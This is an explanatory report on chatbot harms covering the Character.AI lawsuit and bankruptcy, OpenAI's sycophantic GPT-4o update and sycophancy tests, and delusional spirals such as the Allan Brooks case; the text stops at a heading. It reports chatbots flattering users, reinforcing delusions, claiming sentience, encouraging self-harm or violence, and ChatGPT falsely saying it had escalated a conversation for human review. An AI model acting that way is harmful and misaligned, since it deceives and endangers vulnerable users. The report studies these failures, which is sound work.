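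No court decided whether the app caused his death. A therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, but only after he had been using Character.AI for some time, so the diagnosis cannot show whether his distress came from the app, began before it, or both. The complaint says the therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. His parents did not know what the conversations contained. The company had a record of all of them, but there is no public evidence that anyone there had read it.

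### What the court ruled in May 2025

Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway said it had not explained how the two were alike. To count as speech, words must express something, and she was not persuaded that words put together by a language model express an idea or choice of the people who built it.

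She treated the app as a product, which allows a claim for defective design. That claim can cover defects in the app itself, which could include the lack of age checks, but not the ideas expressed in a conversation. She also found it plausible, on the facts alleged, that the company had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother.

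The law professor Eric Goldman attacked the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that words strung together are obviously speech and that the only real question is whose speech they are. He also thinks there is no real line between an app's defects and its content, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the American free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory.

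Goldman's second objection is much stronger for some of the alleged defects than for others. A character's habit of professing love is both a design choice and the content of its messages, so a court would struggle to separate the two. But a plaintiff can describe the lack of an age check or a reporting button without quoting any messages.

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on confidential terms, before any higher court had reviewed the ruling. It therefore remains one judge's preliminary view and binds no other court. The settlement also meant there was no trial, where the company might have had to explain what it had tested before offering the app to children.

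### New limits for teenagers

In December 2024 Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers, meant to be more cautious about romantic and sensitive subjects, and said it would notify users after an hour on the service. By then several families had sued. Lawsuits over teenagers' conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT followed in 2025.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC uses this kind of inquiry to gather information, not to accuse anyone of breaking the law.

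California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month, and it took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

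Parts of this law fit the Setzer case poorly. The rule on sexual material does not clearly cover romantic role-play in text, like the one Garcia described. She cited reports that users averaged more than two hours a day on Character.AI, so a typical user might seldom see a three-hour reminder. The law also does not require a company to test how its characters behave in long conversations with children.

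Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company itself went further in late 2025 and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a step it described as more conservative in many respects than its competitors' policies. The restriction began about three years after the launch. It removes much of the risk for teenagers whom the company correctly identifies, but a 15-year-old who passes for an adult can still have these conversations.

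According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), more than 2.1 million of Character.AI's American accounts, about one in ten, were registered to minors. The number of young people who used the service is uncertain because some may have registered as adults or opened more than one account.

### Tests that could have revealed the risk

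The simplest test would have been to open an account as a 13-year-old and start chatting. Outsiders eventually did this. Garcia's testimony cites a 2025 report by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action. The report's subtitle refers to "Sexual Exploitation, Manipulation, and Violence" on children's accounts. The test needed no internal access to the model and no new technology, so the company could have run it in 2022.

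In a more demanding test, an adult tester or another language model would play a 14-year-old who role-plays with the same character day after day. At set points the teenager would mention his age, say he had stopped seeing a friend, or hint that he did not want to go on living. Testers would record whether the character ended any romance, encouraged him to see other people, and stepped out of the story to direct him to help. They would repeat the test with the characters the app recommended most and with some that users had just made.

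The length of the conversation matters because a filter that checks for words about suicide would miss a request to "come home." Someone who had also read the boy's earlier remarks about suicide would have much better reason for alarm.

Fiction makes this harder, because characters in fantasy stories often threaten to die for each other, and an adult writing a tragedy would not want a helpline number after every scene. The test would therefore need comparison conversations with adults who were only writing stories, to measure how often a safeguard interrupted them unnecessarily.

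Even a very long test with a simulated teenager could not show that a real one would become dependent, because a simulated teenager has no outside life to withdraw from, such as a basketball team to quit. But testers did not need to show dependence. If a character continued a sexual role-play with a test user who had said he was 14, that failure alone would have been enough reason not to offer the app to 12-year-olds, whatever happened to real users afterwards.

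To learn about dependence, the company would have had to ask real users, as Luka could have done. It could perhaps have started with accounts registered to minors that were active for hours every night. It did eventually monitor some individual users. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the data the company later tried to sell included internal risk scores for users it had flagged. It is not publicly known when the company began scoring users or what it did about high scores.

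In a court notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states say the company marketed the service as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". This is a stronger accusation than failing to test, and no court has ruled on it.

### Bankruptcy and the users' chats

Character Technologies, which investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the service if it found no suitable buyer. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, cites court papers in which the company acknowledged that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

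The private conversations of more than 21 million American accounts, including those registered to minors, were among the company's most sensitive assets. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million in cash. Hong found that it had existed for one day when the company selected it, and that the proposed agreement did not require it to keep the existing privacy protections. According to a statement from Oregon's justice department, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), a buyer would also not have had to honour users' requests to delete their data.

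The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They argued that the company had promised never to sell users' data and that state law prohibited the sale, particularly of sensitive chats and chats users wrote as minors. They also said a buyer could not take over the service without the safeguards that state laws on companion chatbots require.

Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a higher bid, worth over $32 million. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The company had asked the court to keep the winning bidder's financial backer confidential. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies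 the backer as Octave Fund I, a New York venture fund.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says that chat histories will move with the service so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

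The exclusion only partly meets the states' main demand. If it depends on a user's age today, it does not cover someone who confided in a character at 15 in 2023 and has since turned 18. If it depends on the age users gave when they registered, it also misses every child who claimed to be an adult.

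## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter. A week after the release, in May, OpenAI published an account of its testing. Character Technologies, by contrast, settled the first wrongful-death lawsuit against it before it might have had to explain in court what it had tested.

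In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the new version, as well as flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some of them remembered events differently from the company's account.

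### How the training came to favour flattery

OpenAI's engineers regularly retrained GPT-4o to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. They first showed the model examples of ideal replies, then used reinforcement learning. In this process, the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals. One might measure whether a reply is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and these weights largely determine how the trained model behaves. If flattering replies get higher total scores, training will make them more common, even if nobody tells the model to flatter people.

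The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

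A hypothetical example shows how this could happen even though each change had looked good separately. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply three points above a flattering one, and two proposed changes each add two points to the flattering reply. With either change alone, the frank reply still scores one point higher, so an engineer who tested the changes separately would have approved both. With both changes, the flattering reply scores one point higher, and training begins to favour it.

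OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update afterwards were more definite, and blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. Both explanations could be right, since the feedback could have caused most of the problem and the other changes some of it. But neither account describes OpenAI retraining the model without one of the changes, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

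### What each check found

The engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Employees called the eventual winner HH.

The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good, including those for behaviour. None of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astonished that OpenAI didn't have one.

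The safety evaluations that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested the model's replies to questions about suicide and health. A model that was too enthusiastic about a bad business plan would still have passed these tests. OpenAI had some tests for deception and false statements, but mainly used them to track its progress over time. It reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products, and in its account it doesn't say whether anyone red-teamed this update.

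In the A/B test, users preferred HH's replies. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day. But the test was not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and was now using that approval as part of the check. If training on thumbs-up ratings had made the model flatter people, OpenAI could not detect the problem by collecting more of those ratings.

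Later research helps explain the favourable result. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes experiments with 2,405 participants by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford University. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict, participants were more certain that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again. An A/B test records users' preference for the chatbot but not its effect on how they handle the conflict.

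In the remaining check, which OpenAI informally called a "vibe check", the company's own experts tried the model. Some said it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

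Both versions could be literally true if the discussion on Slack was not part of the formal testing. OpenAI admits that it overruled a warning, but what it needed to fix depends on how specific the warning was. If the testers had only a vague sense that the tone was wrong, OpenAI mainly needed a better test, whereas if they had already identified sycophancy, it needed to give them more power to stop a launch. The newspaper relies on unnamed sources, but several of them agree, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to describe the warning as vague.

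### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

OpenAI says it had to choose between good test results and some experts' subjective impressions, and that it launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It now describes that decision as "the wrong call".

The good scores were a weak reason to dismiss the experts' concerns. OpenAI had asked the experts to do this work because they might notice problems that the other checks missed, and none of the scores measured what worried them. The decision was not absurd, though, because a company that let any uneasy employee block an update would seldom release one, and it can be arrogant to overrule customers on what they enjoy.

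OpenAI also faced commercial pressure. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, and that this was controversial among colleagues who were used to judging their work as research. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, and HH did well on it. Hannah Wong, a company spokesperson, replied that OpenAI aims to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that it looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits often do show that, but they also rise when people come back for praise. None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI expected the update to hurt people.

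OpenAI did not expect users to notice much. Its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April mention "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. In August 2024, OpenAI had been more candid about the difficulty of describing such changes, writing that users tended to prefer the latest GPT-4o and that it wanted to say exactly how the replies differed but was still researching how to measure this.

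### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly without retraining the model. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI confirmed the reversal in its release notes on Tuesday.

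It is unclear why the public reacted so differently from the users in the A/B test. The people who complained online may have been unusual, and most users may have liked the flattery or ignored it. OpenAI suggested another reason in its first statement, which said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Praise that is pleasant at first can become irritating within days. Once everyone had the update, people could also compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT had praised many of them extravagantly.

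### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was staff's impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a new version first. In its first statement, it had said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several personalities.

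OpenAI's promise about blocking launches is hard to check from outside, because an update it decides not to release leaves no public trace. There is better evidence about the tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, an entry on a website that collects benchmark results, lists a fall in sycophancy of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The size of the fall matters less than the fact that sycophancy was measured, because in April OpenAI's A/B tests had not been able to show it in any detail.

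OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations. It did both for a voice update in June 2025, warning of odd changes in pitch and stray sounds resembling advertisements. But its notes on the ChatGPT updates of 10 February and 3 March 2026 describe only improvements, although both updates changed the style of the model's replies. Users who relied on those notes would learn little more about possible problems than users did in April 2025.

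The commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had already added several safeguards, including reminders to take a break during long sessions. Its researchers had suggested such reminders much earlier, after a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the idea lapsed for months.

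### What the rollback left in place

The rollback removed HH, but the version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG and dating from 27 March, was also too flattering. Altman admitted on X that more than one recent update had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not return to a still older version because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It told the public that people were now using a version with "more balanced behavior", which was true only in comparison with HH.

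There were signs of trouble before HH existed. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing the mysteries of the universe, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Since GG came out only near the end of that month, some of these people had probably been talking to an even earlier version. HH therefore cannot fully explain the delusions that users developed that year. How long OpenAI took to recognize the problem also depends on which version is counted. It acknowledged the problem with HH within four or five days, but by then GG had been in use for a month.

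GPT-4o remained the default model until August, when OpenAI withdrew it and made GPT-5 the default. After protests, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some had become attached to it, much as Replika's users had to their companions. The model they kept choosing was noticeably more sycophantic than GPT-5. In Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, where lower scores mean less sycophancy, GPT-4o scores 14.5, compared with 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons at length before answering.

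OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% was probably several hundred thousand people. OpenAI kept the model available through its API, so wrapper apps could continue to use it.

### Measuring sycophancy in 2026

Researchers now have many tests for sycophancy, but they do not all measure the same thing. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers, 44 of which examined whether a model contradicts a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake. This is the easiest kind of sycophancy to test, because the tester knows the right answer. Only 12 papers covered open praise of the user's abilities or character, and 11 covered endorsing the user's emotions whether or not they were justified. Much of what went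 wrong in April 2025 was sycophancy of these less studied kinds.

How sycophantic a model appears relative to others can depend on the test. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic of the models tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which uses requests for personal advice. Ye and colleagues also point out that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, even though OpenAI had trained it to be less so. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts mostly agreed that unwarranted praise counts as sycophancy, but were divided over gentler behaviour such as softening criticism.

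Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the experiments behind 50 published claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The tendency to abandon a correct answer to a factual question when challenged had largely disappeared from the newer models. But the tendency to adjust praise to a user's stated preference was stronger than in the original study, one of only three effects out of 50 that had grown.

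Even the improvement on facts is uneven. A study by UNESCO and University College London found that users could quickly persuade popular models to abandon established climate science, according to BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict Queen and Zou, who classed an effect as expired when it had mostly disappeared from the overall trend, even if it remained strong in some models.

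Developers also publish scores. *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), a research note on the company's figures, reports that three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Claude Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions. Anthropic has released Petri, the automated tool it uses for such comparisons, so outsiders can run it on other companies' models. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists an independent ranking from June in which Claude Opus 4.8 came first of 16 models, scoring 4.5 out of 5 for resisting pressure to agree. That test has only eight prompts and uses another AI model as the judge, so small differences between models mean little.

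Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance, and found it in 9% of them (quoted in Willison, 2026). The share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. A chatbot with a low average rate of sycophancy can therefore still be unreliable on the subjects where people are most likely to want reassurance, and where there is often no correct answer for a grader to check.

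Most tests also begin with an empty conversation and a user the model knows nothing about. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested the effect of context using two weeks of real interactions from 38 people. Models tended to agree with users more when they had this context. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect, increasing excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample was small and the effect varied between models, but the result gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Standard tests may therefore underestimate how sycophantic a chatbot is towards the people who have told it the most about themselves.

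## Delusional spirals in long chatbot conversations

On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering version of GPT-4o a week earlier. By 24 May, when Brooks stopped believing what ChatGPT told him, he had written to the US National Security Agency to warn that he could break the world's encryption.

His case is one of the best-documented examples of a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up and reinforce a false belief.

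### The Allan Brooks case

As Milton (2026) recounts in *Man vs. Machine*, Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT praised his insight. He wondered whether numbers might change over time. Thirty-six messages into the conversation, ChatGPT told him that he had "pierced the veil". It named his idea "chronoarithmics" and guided him through writing code to test it, although he had no training in programming and didn't understand the code. Then it claimed that the theory had cracked modern cryptography and urged him to alert the authorities. Hardly anyone he wrote to replied, and ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him.

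Brooks had doubts throughout. On the first day he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." A week later he asked whether it was stuck in a role-play, and it said no. It assured him more than 50 times that the discovery was real, according to an account by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues for a psychiatry podcast. When his brother told him he was having delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT wrote a long message arguing that he was not.

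Futurism reports that the exchange took 300 hours over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day, while Milton's dates span 19 days. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the conversation ran to more than a million words.

Another chatbot helped end the spiral. Brooks had already consulted Google's Gemini once, with leading questions, and it had replied that if the theory worked he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked about the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical. This time Gemini put the odds of such a discovery at "approaching 0%". For half an hour he pasted each chatbot's replies into the other, until ChatGPT said that none of it was real. His wording clearly mattered. It may also have mattered that Gemini was starting a new conversation, while ChatGPT's contained weeks of its own claims, but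 one case is not enough to separate these explanations.

ChatGPT then told Brooks, falsely, that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. He complained to the company himself, and its support staff sent mostly generic replies. He told WAER (2026) that he had begun to have suicidal thoughts and was now in therapy. He has since sued OpenAI.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's own safety tools on more than 200 messages from the exchange. The tools classed 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique. This shows that OpenAI could measure the pattern, but it does not support Milton's conclusion that the company had everything it needed to prevent the spiral. Adler already knew the conversation had gone wrong, and his test does not show how many harmless conversations the tools would also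 have flagged. Nolan reports that Adler's complaint was that nothing in the company's safety system acted on the measurement.

### What 19 people's chat logs contained

Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), a team led from Stanford University, collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, to find out what the conversations had in common. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the conversations for which the model is known were with GPT-4o.

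Some participants answered a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation where Brooks now works. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 53 codes, or labels for what a user or chatbot might do in a message, and reduced them to 28. The codes cover flattery, affection, delusional content, the user's mental health, and self-harm and violence. The team then used a Gemini model to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, given the three messages before it. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the most sensitive ones.

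To check the model's labels, Moore and colleagues labelled 560 messages themselves without seeing its answers. The model agreed with the majority of the human raters 77.9% of the time. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.566 against the human majority, and the raters scored 0.613 among themselves. The model therefore agreed with the raters nearly as much as they agreed with one another, partly because the categories are hard for anyone to apply.

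Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. The other codes did not get this complete check, so their percentages are approximate. The percentage for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities is especially doubtful, because the model's labels matched human labels barely more often than chance.

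Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic by the study's definition, which includes restating what the user has just said, as a good listener also does. A more worrying finding is that over a third of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person at some point, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it.

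Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a romantic message, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They tended to continue over 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The researchers adjusted for how far into the conversation each message came, but not for the user's state of mind. Affection from a chatbot may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and invite affection.

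The median conversation had 14 messages, while the mean works out to about 82, so a few very long conversations account for much of the total. Some users had hundreds of conversations within months, so a safeguard that counts messages in a single chat would miss some of the build-up across chats.

The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. These percentages are alarming, but each comes from a few dozen messages, possibly from only a few people, so they can't be treated as general failure rates. One participant, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, wrote about killing people there,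 and the chatbot responded by talking about retribution. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

### Interviews and psychiatric records

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about their spirals for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. Many had begun with practical tasks, as Brooks had with recipes and work emails, then moved on to emotional support, role-play or grand theories. Several came to believe that the chatbot was alive. Some applied for patents or contacted strangers about their discoveries, and some lost sleep, money or relationships. The interviews also cover how people dismissed their families' concerns, which appear in chat logs only when the user mentions them. One participant still had no intention of giving up chatbots, being "too productive with them".

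The teams behind the interviews and the chat-log study share members, and Moore and colleagues say that many of their participants also gave interviews, so the interviews do not independently confirm the chat-log study. Much of what researchers know in detail about spirals therefore comes from one small community of people who believe that a chatbot harmed them.

Danish researchers searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 people treated by one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients (method described in Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). Two researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 of these cases, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved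 eating disorders.

Thirty-two patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness. Gioino (2026), in *Chatbots are 'constantly validating everything' even when you're suicidal*, writes that there were "only 32" such cases among nearly 54,000 records, but the 38 harmful cases come from the same records. Neither count can be used to estimate a rate, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and mentioned them in notes only if the subject came up. The number of notes describing possible harm rose over time. Lead researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard thinks this is partly because staff became more aware of the technology, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

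### How a spiral sustains itself

The usual explanation starts with chatbots' tendency to agree with users. Suppose a user thinks the odds that a theory is right are 1 to 1,000, and that a chatbot is twice as likely to endorse a right theory as a wrong one. Each endorsement doubles the odds, so ten bring them to about even. But if the chatbot would endorse the theory whether or not it was right, the endorsements should not change the odds at all. Brooks was sensible to keep asking for reassurance, but the chatbot's answers hardly depended on whether he was right. In a simulation that Moore and colleagues cite, Kartik Chandra and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot could send even an ideally rational user into a delusional spiral.

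Memory carries the belief from one conversation to the next. Brooks's spiral began soon after OpenAI enabled ChatGPT to draw on a user's earlier chats. A participant in the chat-log study did something similar by hand, asking the chatbot for a message that described its personality and pasting the message into new conversations.

Role-play makes the false belief harder for both the user and the model to detect. It is appropriate for a chatbot to join in a story about a conscious machine if the user wants fiction. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

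Long conversations make all of this worse, because a language model writes each reply by continuing the text so far, including its own earlier replies. If hundreds of those replies treat a theory as real, the next one is more likely to do so too. All that text can also weaken the effect of the model's safety training. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards were less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that broke its safety rules.

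OpenAI also admitted in the same post that if someone who had not slept for two nights said they were invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could subtly reinforce the belief. The company had prioritised acute self-harm, so safeguards for cases like this were weaker from the start.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these influences in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using the logs of 19 people from the same project. In their statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with each turn. They estimated an initial strength, *β*, and a rate of decay for each direction of influence. The model adds together the effects of earlier messages, so influence can build up when new delusional messages arrive before the effects of old ones have faded. The last column below gives the average accumulated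 influence as a multiplier on the odds that a message is delusional, where 1 means no effect.

| Direction of influence | Initial strength (*β*) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

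A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect shrinks by nearly four-fifths within one turn. A chatbot's own delusional message affects its later replies less strongly at first, but about three-quarters of the effect remains after one turn. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's effect on its own replies was the strongest of the four influences measured.

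If this is right, reducing sycophancy will not be enough, because a chatbot also needs to recover after it has endorsed something false. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing for this recovery directly. A test that starts with an empty conversation cannot measure it, because the chatbot has not yet endorsed anything false.

### Does the chatbot cause the delusion?

Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of their model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, and it matched the logs much less well. This is evidence that chatbot messages help to predict what users write next, but it doesn't show that they cause it. Someone entering a manic episode may write more delusional messages each day whatever the chatbot replies. Labelling errors could also distort the results. If the labelling software misses a user's delusional remark but flags the chatbot's elaboration of it, the chatbot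 will seem to have introduced an idea that the user already held. The researchers acknowledge that there may be hidden causes and that their model treats the labels as error-free.

A bigger problem is that the chat-log study included only people who reported harm and whose logs showed delusions, so it cannot show how often similar conversations end well. Psychosis also occurs without chatbots. As early as 1919, psychiatrists were describing patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. Other people later had delusions about radio and television, though the technology did not necessarily cause them. As with Replika's users, the illness may also have come first and led people to the chatbot.

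Unlike a radio, a chatbot can reply to a person's theory with praise and a plan for telling the government. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Gioino that people with delusional disorders have never before had somebody constantly reinforcing them. That is an overstatement, because psychiatrists have long known of *folie à deux*, in which two people come to share a delusion. But few people have had such a partner available at any hour.

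Individual cases support different conclusions about the chatbot's role. Nolan reports that Alex Taylor had bipolar and schizoaffective disorders before he came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software. ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage his anger, and police shot and killed him after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. Because he was already ill, the chatbot could at most have made his illness worse. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the primary cause.

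Brooks's case is better evidence that a chatbot can start the process, because he had no psychiatric history and ChatGPT supplied most of the theory. He smoked a lot of cannabis, which can contribute to psychosis, but in Milton's account the heavy smoking began near the end, when he was already convinced. It is less certain that he was psychotic. The standard American diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in the face of conflicting evidence, but Brooks kept looking for evidence and gave up the belief within an afternoon or so once he found some that he trusted. He may have been a sane man whom a persuasive and persistent chatbot had misinformed, which would mean that people without any mental illness are at risk too.

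### The label "AI psychosis"

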